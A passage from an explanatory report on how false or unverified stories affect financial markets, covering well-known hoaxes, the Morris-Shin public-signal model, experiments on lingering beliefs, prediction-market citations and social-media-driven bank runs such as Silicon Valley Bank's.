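If the pattern is real, it also makes price effects harder to measure. Suppose a fake article raises a share price by 3% on Tuesday and the company announces poor results on Wednesday. A 3% fall that day might be the correction of the fake, the reaction to the results or both, and researchers can't separate these in an event study without many comparable announcements.

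### Whole markets and single assets

Hoaxes about one asset usually cause larger price moves than hoaxes about the whole economy. Five well-known cases show the range.

| False or disputed claim | Asset | Largest move | Time until a denial or exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion near the Pentagon, 2023 | S&P 500 | about −0.3% | minutes |
| SEC approval of Bitcoin funds, 2024 | Bitcoin | about +2% | about 15 minutes |
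| $31 billion bid for Twitter, 2015 | Twitter shares | nearly +8% | about 5 minutes |
| United Airlines bankruptcy, 2008 | United shares | −76% | about 20 minutes |
| Invented earnings at Farmland Partners, 2018 | Farmland shares | about −40% | disputed in court for years |

On 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts shared an apparently AI-generated picture of smoke beside the Pentagon. The S&P 500 dipped and recovered within minutes. A false report of explosions at the White House in 2013 moved the index about three times as far, probably in part because it came from a news agency's own account.

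On 9 January 2024, hackers used an even more authoritative source, the SEC's X account, to announce that the SEC had approved the first American exchange-traded funds to hold Bitcoin directly. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000, then fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC disowned the post. The small rise is not surprising, because many investors expected approval and had already bought. The SEC approved the funds the next day, but the post was still disinformation because it reported a decision that the SEC had not yet announced.

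SUNY Poly's *Paper on financial 'Fake News' the Most Downloaded* (2018) describes the hoax about Twitter, which used an imitation of Bloomberg's website. CNBC anchor Carl Quintanilla passed on the story and told viewers within five minutes that it was a hoax. Twitter's share price then fell back. Prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price, reacted later than the share price did. Options traders may have been more doubtful, or only slower.

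An article on Seeking Alpha by a writer using the name Rota Fortunae alleged that 310% of Farmland Partners' 2017 earnings "could be made-up" and that the property company might become insolvent. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets*, the shares lost more than 40% in a day. The company called the claims false, but investors had no quick way to tell who was right. The people behind the article had bet that the share price would fall, and the company's lawsuit against them took three years.

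Single assets move further than indexes partly because one claim can affect nearly all of their value. Shareholders may lose everything in a bankruptcy, but even a real explosion in Washington would have little effect on the profits of most companies in the index. It also takes much more money to move an index, and traders have more to gain by correcting it. The tariff headline of April 2025 was an exception because tariffs affect most large companies' profits and liquidity was low that week. This fits the vulnerability view's emphasis on the state of the market.

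The cases also suggest that prices recover faster when somebody can quickly disprove the claim, as the noise view predicts. United is the main counterexample. Anyone could confirm on Monday that its bankruptcy was six years old, but its shares still took a week to recover fully.

### Which false reports get studied

Hoaxes become famous mostly because they move prices. Suppose 1,000 false posts circulate, of which 990 have no effect and ten move a price by 5%. The average effect is 0.05%, but a researcher who studies only the ten will report 5%. The table of hoaxes is therefore useful for judging how severe the effect of a false report can be, but not for estimating the typical effect.

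The evidence is also distorted in the other direction, because researchers can date a price's recovery only if somebody has identified the falsehood. A price can recover only if investors find out or lose interest, and claims that are easy to disprove are probably overrepresented, so recovery looks faster than it is. Promotional articles that nobody exposed may have kept a price too high for much longer than those about Galena did.

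Prosecuted cases also leave out most large companies. *Characterizing Fake News Targeting Corporations* (2024) examined false stories about S&P 500 companies. The most frequently targeted companies had plenty of coverage from reputable publishers but less attention on social media, and the stories clustered in particular periods. If false stories appear mainly when a company is already in the news, their effect on its share price is hard to separate from that of the accurate coverage.

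Researchers can avoid these problems by collecting rumours before anyone knows whether they are true. Jia, Redigolo and colleagues, in *Can Social Media Distort Price Discovery*, did this with merger rumours, most of which do not come true. Rumours with more activity on Twitter caused larger immediate price reactions, although they were no more likely to come true. The extra reaction took eight weeks to reverse, and it was stronger when influential users spread the rumour and when professional investors owned little of the target company.

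Prices reversed more quickly in Kargarzadeh and colleagues' data on merger rumours. The data come from a commercial news product developed by a firm to which some of the researchers belong. Shares moved by an average of 0.24% in the rumour's direction on the same day, then 0.32% the other way before the next ordinary report about a deal, usually within days. This is compatible with Jia and colleagues' result, because they isolate the additional effect of heavy discussion on Twitter, while this average covers all merger rumours.

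Eight weeks is much longer than prices took to recover from any of the famous hoaxes. An official can deny a false headline within minutes, but two companies that are not negotiating often have no reason to say so. If no merger happens, there is also no set date on which investors learn that the rumour was wrong.

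## How false and unverified stories change market expectations

A share price can recover from a false report while many investors still believe it, as long as other investors have enough money to trade against them. Their belief could still affect what they buy next month or how they react to the next rumour. Event studies track only the price, so researchers need other measures of what investors believe.

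### What each measure of expectations misses

The most direct way to measure expectations is to ask people about them. AlphaGalileo's *Good news, false expectations?* describes a survey that asked more than 7,000 people in the United States and Germany, from fund managers to members of the public, how old news about a company would affect future returns on its shares. Johannes Wohlfart, one of the economists who ran the survey, says that many people think of the company's better prospects but forget that everyone else has heard the news too, so the price has often already moved. Researchers could not have found this mistake from share prices. But most regular surveys appear monthly or quarterly, which is too slow to measure the effect of a rumour that lasts an hour, and respondents usually lose nothing by answering carelessly.

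Option prices change within seconds, and they reflect both how likely investors think an event is and how much they will pay to insure against it. Suppose a contract pays $100 if the S&P 500 falls by at least 20% within a year. Investors who put the chance of such a fall at 8% might pay $8 for the contract, but so might investors who put it at 5%, because people often pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. If a false report raises the price from $8 to $10, investors may think a crash is more likely, or they may only be willing to pay more to insure against one.

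To estimate expected inflation, analysts compare ordinary government bonds with bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. If the ordinary bond yields 4.5% a year and the inflation-linked one 2.1%, the two earn about the same when inflation averages 2.4%, so analysts take 2.4% as the market's expectation. But inflation-linked bonds are usually harder to sell, and in a panic investors might demand an extra 0.3 percentage points of yield to hold them. Their yield would then rise to 2.4% and the measure of expected inflation would fall to 2.1%, even if investors' inflation expectations had not changed.

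A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 62 cents suggests a probability of 62%. The people who trade the most money have the most influence on that price, so it may differ from what most traders believe.

The three market measures also cannot distinguish people who buy because they believe a rumour from people who doubt it but buy because they expect others to believe it.

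### Why a doubted claim can still move investors

John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, turned this idea into a model. Each investor makes a choice, such as the price at which to trade a share, and wants it to be close both to the share's true value and to everyone else's choices:

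choice = (1 − *r*) × expected true value + *r* × expected average choice.

The number *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the investor cares about matching others. A trader who plans to sell within minutes would have a high *r*, while a pension fund that will hold the share for decades would have a low one.

Investors have two pieces of information. Everyone sees the public signal and knows that everyone else has seen it, while each investor's private signal is known only to that investor. Both contain random errors. The *precision* of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error, so a higher number means a more accurate signal. If the public signal has precision *α* and private signals have precision *β*, the weight that investors give to the public signal is

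*α* / (*α* + *β*(1 − *r*)).

Suppose an investor's own research values a share at 100, a widely seen post implies a value of 120, *α* is 1 and *β* is 4. With *r* = 0, the post gets a weight of 20% and the investor chooses 104. With *r* = 0.8, its weight rises to 56% and the investor chooses 111. In both cases, the investor thinks the share is worth 104.

The extra 7 comes from guessing what others think. The investor can't see other people's research, so assumes that it points to 104 on average. Others will combine their research with the post in the same proportions, so their average estimate should be 0.8 × 104 + 0.2 × 120 = 107.2. By the same reasoning, they will expect everyone else's estimate to be about 109.8. Each further step brings the figure closer to 120, because the post is the only information that everybody shares. Investors with a higher *r* give more weight to the later steps.

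Because everyone in this model is rational, it helps explain why professionals react to claims they doubt. But it fits false reports imperfectly. The model's public signal is an honest estimate whose reliability investors know, whereas a hoaxer chooses the error and investors can only guess how reliable an anonymous account is. A post in a personalised feed is also not fully public, because a trader who sees it can't be sure who else has. A banner on financial television is closer to the model's public signal.

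### When a public signal does more harm than good

In the model, the benefits of matching others cancel out across investors, since one person's gain is another's loss. Morris and Shin therefore judge the outcome only by how far choices are from the true value. The average squared error is

(*α* + *β*(1 − *r*)²) / (*α* + *β*(1 − *r*))².

The table applies both formulas to public signals of different precision, with *β* = 4 and *r* = 0.8.

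| Precision of public signal (*α*) | Weight if accuracy were all that mattered | Actual weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 20% | 0.36 |
| 0.48 | 11% | 38% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 20% | 56% | 0.36 |
| 2.4 | 38% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 50% | 83% | 0.18 |

A signal with a precision of 1 contains real information but makes investors' choices less accurate than they would be without it. Some readers took this result as an argument that central banks should publish less.

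Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model favours openness. Making the public signal more precise does harm only if its precision is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) times that of private signals, and this fraction is never more than one eighth. In the table the fraction is 0.12, so the error rises until *α* reaches 0.48 and falls after that. A public signal as precise as private ones is always better than none. Central banks spend far more on economic analysis than any single investor, so Svensson thought their announcements would easily meet both conditions.

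Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, but pointed to a second threshold. A public signal is better than none only if *α* exceeds *β*(2*r* − 1), which is 2.4 in the table. When *α* is 1, improving the signal would therefore help, but removing it would help more. James and Lawler (2007) later found in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* that the original warning becomes considerably stronger when a central bank also acts directly on the economy.

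Svensson's defence depends on the quality of official information, so it gives little reassurance about rumours. An anonymous post could easily have less than an eighth of the precision of a professional's research. When precision is that low, a slightly more reliable source can do more harm, because investors' reliance on it grows faster than its accuracy justifies. In Dugast and Foucault's model of fast trading, the rare mistakes of trusted sources pose a similar danger.

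### Beliefs that outlast a correction

Both sides of this debate assume that investors discard a claim once they know it is wrong. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) tests whether they do. It is probably the research behind a September 2026 *Irish Times* article about why investors keep believing stories they know are false.

Musolff and colleagues asked 1,500 people online to guess what share of analysts had rated each of four imaginary companies positively. Any share from 0 to 100% was equally likely, so the best guess without further information was 50%. Participants then saw one analyst's verdict on each company. For two companies, the analyst only called the company good or bad. For the other two, the analyst also gave reasons, such as a talented management team. Participants knew there was a 50% chance that the analyst was talking about a different company.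 They guessed, learned whether the verdict applied, and guessed again. If it did not apply, the best guess was still 50%. One in ten participants could win $30, and more accurate guesses improved their odds.

Final guesses were still 1.3 percentage points from 50%, in the direction of the verdict, after an irrelevant verdict without reasons, and 4.2 points after one with a story. A single relevant verdict should move a guess by about 17 points, from 50% to about 67%, so the discredited story kept about a quarter of the influence that a valid verdict should have.

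The researchers then varied the experiment to find the cause. Stories still had an extra effect of about 3 points when participants knew from the start that the verdict concerned another company, so a missed correction does not explain the effect. With neutral stories, the extra effect shrank to 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. When participants described a company aloud after the correction, their tone of voice followed a false story's direction about twice as strongly as a bare verdict's. Musolff and colleagues suggest that a vivid story reminds people of similar good or bad companies, and that people can discard the verdict but not these associations. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

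Klement (2026), in *Story-telling animals*, concludes from the experiment that the damage from misinformation happens as soon as people read it and apparently can't be fully reversed. This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Participants gave their final answers almost immediately and knew nothing else about the companies, whereas investors in a real company soon see new results and other people's analysis. The experiment does not show how long the effect lasts.

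Florian Zimmermann, one of the researchers, warns in ECONtribute's *Why we prefer stories to statistics* that AI-generated sound and video could make false stories harder to forget. The experiment only weakly supports this. The extra effect of a story was 3.5 points when an animated analyst read it in a video and 2.4 points when it was presented in writing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

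Lingering beliefs of this kind might help explain why United Airlines' shares took a week to recover from the false bankruptcy story of 2008, but nobody has tested this.

### Investors who follow people they agree with

A correction has no effect on someone who never sees it. *Echo Chambers* (Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins, 2021) examines 33 million posts made by about 400,000 users of StockTwits between 2013 and mid-2020. Investors on this social network can label their posts bullish if they expect a price to rise and bearish if they expect it to fall.

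Bulls were five times more likely than bears to follow another bull on the same share. When bulls and bears were compared on the same share and the same day, to remove the effect of that day's news, declaring oneself a bull raised the usual rate of following other bulls by 41%. Over 50 days, a bull saw 62 more bullish posts and 24 fewer bearish ones than a bear did.

Users who announced a trade were two to three times more likely than users who expressed the same opinion without trading to follow people who agreed with them, although investors with money at stake have good reason to hear opposing views. Professionals also preferred agreement, though less strongly than others. The preference for agreement was nearly twice as strong around earnings announcements, even though the new figures could resolve disagreements.

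These opinions were also poor forecasts. After a bullish post, the share's abnormal return over the next five trading days was 1.9% lower on average, and after a bearish post it was 1.9% higher. The shortfall was 2.3% for users who had seen only one opinion in the previous month, and about a percentage point smaller for those who had seen an even mixture. People who choose one-sided reading may be worse investors anyway, so this doesn't prove that the reading caused their worse results.

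Cookson and colleagues did not check whether the posts were true, so their findings show how a false story could survive among people who want to believe it, but not how often this happens. The findings also complicate the beauty-contest model, because if bulls and bears read different posts, few posts are public in Morris and Shin's sense. A false story may then be less likely to move everyone together and more likely to persist in one camp. Trading volume was higher when users' feeds were divided this way, as one would expect if the two camps were trading with each other.

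### The essay about a crisis in 2028

In February 2026, a widely read story that contained no false report coincided with a fall in share prices. "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" appeared on the newsletter site Substack over the weekend before Monday 23 February. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* names the story's authors as James van Geelen, who runs the small firm Citrini Research, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor.

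The essay takes the form of a memo from June 2028. In this scenario, as summarised by Fortune (2026), AI has replaced large numbers of white-collar workers, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38%. Companies produce more than ever, but people who have lost their salaries spend less and struggle to repay their mortgages.

The essay's preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In *How Dangerous Is This Market?*, Greenberg quotes the authors as certain that parts of it would not come true. The essay was therefore not misinformation. It was also not an unverified report, because nobody can confirm or deny an imagined event in 2028.

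FXStreet's *Citrini's AI doom report sees software, payment stocks tumble* (2026) says that the essay had over 22 million views on X alone and that commentators partly blamed it for Monday's falls in software and payments companies' shares. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* reports that the wider market also fell, with the Dow Jones down 1.7%, the Nasdaq Composite down 1.1% and the S&P 500 down 1%.

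Commentators disagreed about how much of the selling the essay caused. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called it the primary reason, but TheStreet Pro noted that the financial media spent most of the day blaming President Trump's attempts to preserve his tariffs. Software shares had also been falling for weeks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, put their earlier losses at $2 trillion or more, after new abilities of Anthropic's AI model Claude seemed to threaten software companies' products. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, said only that the essay may have played a role.

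The American stock market was closed when the essay came out, so its effect cannot be tested in the usual way, by looking for a price move in the minutes after publication. Shah told Bloomberg that the reaction was larger than the authors had expected. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) describes Shah as chief investment officer at Lotus Technology Management and reports that Shah called for a tax on gains from AI.

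Even if the essay caused the entire fall, investors may not have panicked. If they thought a crisis would reduce the S&P 500 by 38%, as in the scenario, they would only have had to raise their estimate of its probability by 2.6 percentage points to lower the index by about 1% (0.026 × 38% ≈ 1%). An essay that draws attention to a neglected risk could reasonably change their estimate by that much.

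The scenario's economics may have been wrong, however. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal based on current data. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Lichtenberg quotes, argued that if AI produced a flood of goods, prices would fall until most people could afford them. A reader who agreed with Cowen might still have sold on Monday morning because they expected others to sell. Index prices don't show whether people sold for that reason or because they found the scenario convincing.

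Krugman compares the essay with the 1938 radio play *War of the Worlds*, which frightened thousands of Americans although it was occasionally announced as drama. Those listeners thought that Martians were landing, but no one has shown that investors mistook a memo dated 2028 for news. The experiments by Musolff and colleagues are a closer parallel, because a story with a strong positive or negative message influenced people who knew from the start that it did not apply. A clear label may therefore not remove a scenario's emotional effect.

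The fall in share prices was too small to support Lichtenberg's view that the episode is evidence that viral stories could cause a crash and then a downturn. Goldman Sachs estimated that a 10% drop in share prices, sustained until the middle of 2026, would reduce American economic growth by about half a percentage point. Monday's fall in the S&P 500 was a tenth of that size, and Lichtenberg reported the next day that the index was less than 2% lower than a month before.

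The case is more useful as a test of the three views. The noise view assumes that someone quickly exposes a false claim, but nobody can do that for a scenario set two years ahead. The corrupted-information view is hard to apply because the authors were open about what they had written. The vulnerability view fits best, since investors were already nervous about AI and tariffs.

### Prediction-market prices quoted as news

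Investors also encounter forecasts as numbers, such as the prices on prediction markets. News organisations have begun to quote these markets alongside opinion polls, and in January 2026 Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, announced a partnership with the prediction market Polymarket. A motivated trader can move a price on such a market, and a journalist may then report it as the market's judgement. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, September 2026) examines how often news reports cite the market after large price moves and how much money those moves involve.

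Researchers matched 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 with 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned prediction markets. A language model found 1,582 sentences that quoted odds and linked 918 of them to a particular market. Two people independently checked a sample of 303 sentences and agreed with nearly all of the model's labels. The researchers identified 44,976 *dislocations*, price moves of at least five percentage points during unusually heavy one-sided trading. They then compared how often journalists cited a market's odds in the three days after a dislocation and in ordinary weeks for the same market.

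The citation rate was about 33% higher after a dislocation (about 42% for financial markets). The increase appeared in both years for sports, politics, finance and cryptocurrency, but not for culture, weather or technology. The amount of money previously traded in a market predicted citations far better than the size of the move did. Only 1.4% of dislocations led to a citation within a week.

Ibrahim and Zaki used the trading that usually accompanied price changes to estimate the cost of a five-point move. They divided this cost by the citation rate and called the result *epistemic leverage*.

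| Group of markets | Typical cost of a five-point move | Moves cited within a week | Cost divided by citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least prominent fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% | about $940,000 |
| Most prominent fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% | about $820,000 |

Obscure markets are cheap to move, but journalists rarely quote them, so the ratio is similar for both groups. In the most prominent markets, someone would have to make about 14 such moves to expect one citation. Ibrahim and Zaki note that political campaigns, industry groups and governments could afford this.

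The ratio is an unreliable estimate of what it would cost a trader to generate a news story. As the researchers point out, a trader who moves a price still owns the contracts and can sell them, so the trader may lose much less than the amount traded. But the ratio also counts citations that the market would have received anyway. If a move raises the citation rate by a third, only about a quarter of the citations after it are extra. As a rough estimate, each extra citation of a prominent market would then involve more than $3 million of trading.

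The study does not show that anyone manipulated a price, because the same event can both move a market and prompt an article. Citations still rose by about 27% when the researchers counted only those on later days, but journalists could have been reacting late to the same event. The cost estimates cover only the 43% of contracts in which trading had a measurable effect on the price.

Ibrahim and Zaki did not measure whether the quoted odds changed anyone's beliefs. Morris and Shin's model suggests that they could, because a price that few people noticed on Polymarket becomes a public signal once a national newspaper prints it. The price may then also become harder to interpret. Morris and colleagues warned that a central bank which shapes market expectations "will see merely its own reflection" when it looks to markets for guidance. A newsroom could have the same problem if readers trade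 on the odds it quotes and it then reports the new price as fresh evidence.

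## Whether social media posts can cause a bank run

An unverified post saying that a bank is about to collapse may become accurate the same day, partly because people who read it withdraw their deposits. How likely this is depends on how many deposits the bank can lose without failing.

### How a solvent bank can fail

Suppose a bank owes depositors 100 and holds 10 in cash and 100 in long-term loans that borrowers will repay in full. Its *capital*, the 110 it owns minus the 100 it owes, is 10. It uses its cash to pay the first depositors who withdraw. After that it has to sell loans, and buyers who know it is in a hurry will pay only 80% of the loans' value.

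| Deposits withdrawn | Loans sold, at full value | Loans left | Deposits left | Capital left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 30 | 25 | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 75 | 25 | 30 | −5 |

The bank becomes insolvent once more than half of its deposits leave. In general, the most it can lose is

*W* = *C* + *K* × *f*/(1 − *f*),

where *C* is its cash, *K* its capital and *f* the fraction of their value that the loans fetch. Here *W* is 10 + 10 × 4 = 50. If bad loans had already reduced the bank's capital to 5, *W* would be only 30.

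The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 how depositors' expectations can cause a bank run. A depositor who expects few others to withdraw has no reason to do so, but one who expects most of them to withdraw should do so at once, before the bank runs out of money. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it. Their model doesn't determine which one people will hold, so a false rumour could start a run.

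In 2005 Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner removed some of this uncertainty by assuming that each depositor has slightly different information about the bank's health. Depositors then run if the bank's health is below a single level. In a simplified version, a depositor whose information puts the bank exactly at that level can't tell whether others are more or less worried, and treats every total of withdrawals from 0 to 100 as equally likely. Suppose a depositor who stays gains 1 if the bank survives and loses 4 if it fails. Staying is then worthwhile only if the chance of survival is above 80%, so the bank must be able to survive withdrawals of 80. That takes capital of 17.5, since 10 + 17.5 × 4 = 80. In this model, depositors run on a bank with capital of 10 even though it could repay everyone if they waited.

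Real banks can operate with less capital because many depositors have insurance or pay no attention. If the government guarantees 60 of the example bank's 100 in deposits and those customers stay, at most 40 can be withdrawn, so a rumour cannot make the bank insolvent. Social media can weaken the protection that comes from inattention. A burst of posts alerts depositors to a problem and makes each expect more withdrawals by the others, much as widely seen information gets extra weight in Morris and Shin's model.

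### The fall of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. It had put much of their deposits into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. A ten-year bond that cost 100 and pays 1.5% a year is worth about 80 once new bonds pay 4%. Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, point out that such a loss need not threaten a bank that keeps its bonds until they are repaid, but that withdrawals can force it to sell them sooner.

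SVB's bond losses were unexceptional. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) estimated that its assets had lost about 12% of their market value, close to the median for the banks in the study. Its depositors were more unusual. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits up to $250,000, published a study of the failed banks' accounts in May 2026. According to veridelisi's summary of the study, *Dissecting Depositor Flight*, 94% of SVB's domestic deposits were uninsured, and its top depositors held 39% of all deposits.

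On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Customers then withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to The Star's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025), and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Signature Bank in New York failed two days later. The government guaranteed all deposits at both banks, which spared uninsured depositors $16.7 billion in losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). First Republic, a California bank, failed on 1 May. Investment Executive's *Lessons from a modern run on the bank* cites the FDIC's finding that SVB and Signature lost half of their deposits in three business days, and First Republic nearly half.

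SVB's solvency before the run is debatable. If its customers had accepted low interest for years, the bank could have held its bonds until they paid out in full. If customers had gradually demanded 4%, it would have been paying 4% on money that earned 1.5%. Its solvency therefore depended on depositors keeping their money there at low interest, so SVB is a poor example of rumours causing a clearly healthy bank to fail.

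Much of what spread on Twitter was also true. Cookson and colleagues found that tweets about SVB increased sharply on the morning of 9 March, after the bank's announcement. The first came from investors, who used the bank's stock-market symbol. Later that day, people who called the bank by name joined in. Many of these later users described themselves as founders or entrepreneurs, so they were likely customers. From 8 to 13 March, users posted 6,528 tweets about SVB with words such as "withdraw", about five times as many as about First Republic, the next most discussed bank.

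The researchers also tracked old posts that recirculated during the run. Of 31,642 tweets about banks posted before the run, only 12 got at least 30 reposts after it began. Ten of the 12 came from a January thread in which an account called Raging Capital Ventures had correctly pointed out SVB's bond losses and dependence on uninsured deposits. Another was about problems at Signature.

The twelfth was misleading. It showed a customer in a Bank of America branch complaining of missing money, but the cause was a technical fault the bank had fixed in January. People reposted it 66 times during the run, and a viewer could easily have missed the date. Bank of America was in no serious danger, so the clearest piece of misinformation the researchers identified did not cause a run.

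### Banks that people tweeted about

Nobody knows how fast SVB's customers would have left without Twitter, so the bank's failure can't show how much Twitter added to the run. Cookson and colleagues therefore compared other banks. They collected 5.4 million tweets that mentioned a listed bank's stock-market symbol between January 2020 and 13 March 2023, and divided the banks into thirds by the number of tweets about them from 1 January to 15 February. Banks in the top third had a median of 344 tweets per 30 days, and those in the bottom third had 22.5. The tweets used for this ranking came before the run, so they can't have been a reaction to it.

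Cookson and colleagues had no daily withdrawal figures, so they used the fall in each bank's share price from 1 to 14 March to measure how badly the run affected it. In their August 2025 revision, they report that much-discussed banks lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value than other banks. The 2023 draft put the difference at 6.6 points. Banks with more Twitter exposure had larger losses and larger deposit outflows over the quarter, especially if they already had classic weaknesses. During the run, a bank's share price also tended to fall after a burst of tweets, again mostly at the weaker banks.

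The draft had emphasised negative tweets, but in the revision the researchers find that a negative tone did not amplify the risk of a run, while the amount of attention did, particularly when people reposted widely. *Social Media Monitoring to Predict Bank Runs*, an article from summer 2026, examines 160,000 tweets about SVB, Signature and a control group, and reports unusually negative sentiment about both failed banks before the runs. Both findings can be true, because negative posts can be a symptom of a bank's trouble without making it worse. If attention raises the risk of a run, a bank that denies a rumour loudly may add to that risk by spreading the rumour further.

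None of these tests separated true posts from false ones. Twitter exposure is also not random. A bank that people discuss online probably has customers who follow financial news closely and would have reacted quickly anyway. SVB's customers reportedly also warned one another by phone, text message, Slack and WhatsApp, and Cookson and Schiller (2023) acknowledge that nobody has data on those conversations. Private messages between the same people may have caused some of the effect attributed to Twitter.

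### What the payment records show

Most large American transfers go through Fedwire, a payment system run by the Federal Reserve, so its records can show depositors moving money out of a bank. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used confidential Fedwire records to examine 663 banks that sent at least 30 payments a day. They counted a bank as having a run if its net outflow on any day from 9 to 14 March 2023 was more than five standard deviations above normal.

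They found 22 such banks, only two of which failed during those days. Some lost the equivalent of 10% of their assets in a day. The total value of payments rose much more than their number, which suggests that a few very large depositors were moving their money. Smaller payments, which mostly go through a different system, looked no different from those on other days, so ordinary households seem hardly to have run. A later FDIC study of customers' accounts reached a similar result. According to Banking Dive, fully insured depositors at the three failed banks "generally did not run", and the very largest customers were more likely to leave than other uninsured ones.

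The timing also suggests that depositors were reacting to accurate news. At the other banks that had runs on Friday 10 March, depositors withdrew most of the money after the FDIC announced that SVB had failed. Nineteen banks had runs on Monday, even though the government had guaranteed deposits at SVB and Signature the evening before. The runs were over by 14 March, and Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's blog, notes that the highly unusual outflows lasted only two days.

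Most of the 22 banks survived by borrowing, chiefly from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-backed lenders to banks, rather than by selling their bonds at a loss. A bank that can borrow the full value of its loans doesn't have to accept 80% for them, so that step in the worked example no longer applies. By the end of June the average survivor had regained the deposits it had lost relative to other banks, but it was paying noticeably higher interest.

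### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies disagree about how to recognise a run. Cipriani and colleagues found runs at 22 banks, but only nine of these were among the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20%. Four of the 22 had no listed shares, which implies that about half of the listed banks with runs had smaller falls. Investors may have sold shares because they expected lower profits or tighter regulation, so the figure of 4.3 percentage points measures the effect of Twitter exposure on shareholders much better than its effect on depositors. Cookson and colleagues' deposit figures are more relevant, but they cover a whole quarter and can't show whether posts came before withdrawals.

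They disagree much less about the cause. Even if a few large depositors drove a run, they could have learned of the danger from Twitter, where start-up founders with millions in one bank were posting. Cipriani and colleagues know which bank sent each payment but not which customer ordered it, or why. They too found that weak finances only partly explain which banks had runs, because many banks with worse figures had none. Listed banks were much more likely to have a run, and the researchers take this as a sign that public information helped depositors act together. They kept this conclusion in their June 2026 revision.

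Everyone can see a listed bank's share price fall, and listed banks also get more newspaper articles and tweets than unlisted ones, so the effects of each are hard to separate. FindKnowDo's *NY Fed Economists Say Media Exposure Shaped Investor Perceptions* describes research in which press coverage made investors more sensitive to a bank's risks whatever its actual condition, so newspapers may have had a similar effect to Twitter. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) cites both 2023 studies as evidence that information and coordination were central to the run. It also cautions that models of what depositors knew are hard to validate, because a small error in the assumed information can change the outcome a model predicts.

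Public attention probably helped to determine which weak banks had runs in March 2023, but neither study shows that false posts did.

### Twitter and deposits in calmer years

The effect of posts is hard to isolate during a panic, because many things happen at once. Gam, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, instead studied listed American banking groups from 2009 to 2022. They asked whether poor profits drove away more deposits if people had tweeted about the bank in the previous six months. They focused on non-core deposits, such as uninsured fixed-term deposits, which customers move most readily.

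When return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) fell by 10 percentage points, much-discussed banks lost more non-core deposits than little-discussed banks. The difference was about 1% of a bank's assets, or about 0.6% after the researchers controlled for events that affected all banks in the same quarter. They describe the much-discussed banks' response as 74% stronger, but that percentage is unreliable because they estimated the little-discussed banks' response very imprecisely. The effect appeared only when profits were below normal, and it was larger at banks that relied more on non-core deposits. There was no such effect on core deposits, such as current accounts and insured savings.

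Attention again mattered more than tone, by a factor of about three. Most of the tweets the researchers could assign to a topic were about share prices or the banks' finances. The researchers did not check whether the tweets were accurate.

Gam and colleagues also used a natural experiment, Twitter's doubling of the maximum tweet length to 280 characters in November 2017. Tweets about previously little-discussed banks then rose by 38% relative to tweets about other banks, and the little-discussed banks' non-core deposits became more than twice as responsive to profits. This effect seems too large for the extra tweets to explain. The median bank in the study had only about 80 tweets in the period used to measure attention, so the change probably added a few dozen posts per bank at most. Something else may have changed for smaller banks at about the same time.

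### Runs that began with false rumours

Older bank runs are a more direct test of the effect of false rumours than the runs of 2023. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search old American newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. There was no federal deposit insurance for nearly all of that period, so depositors had good reason to act on a rumour.

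Weak banks were more likely to have runs, but strong ones had them too, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of those that had a run failed in the same year, while the strongest tenth rarely failed after a run. Many survivors paid everyone who asked, borrowed from other banks or took in fresh money from their owners. In 28% of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank temporarily stopped paying out, often while examiners checked its books.

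The study also identified 53 runs on national banks that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion. Only about six of these banks (11%) failed, and those turned out to be weak or fraudulent. The runs did no significant harm to the local economy. These findings are the best evidence against the idea that a false report can destroy a sound bank, and they support the vulnerability view.

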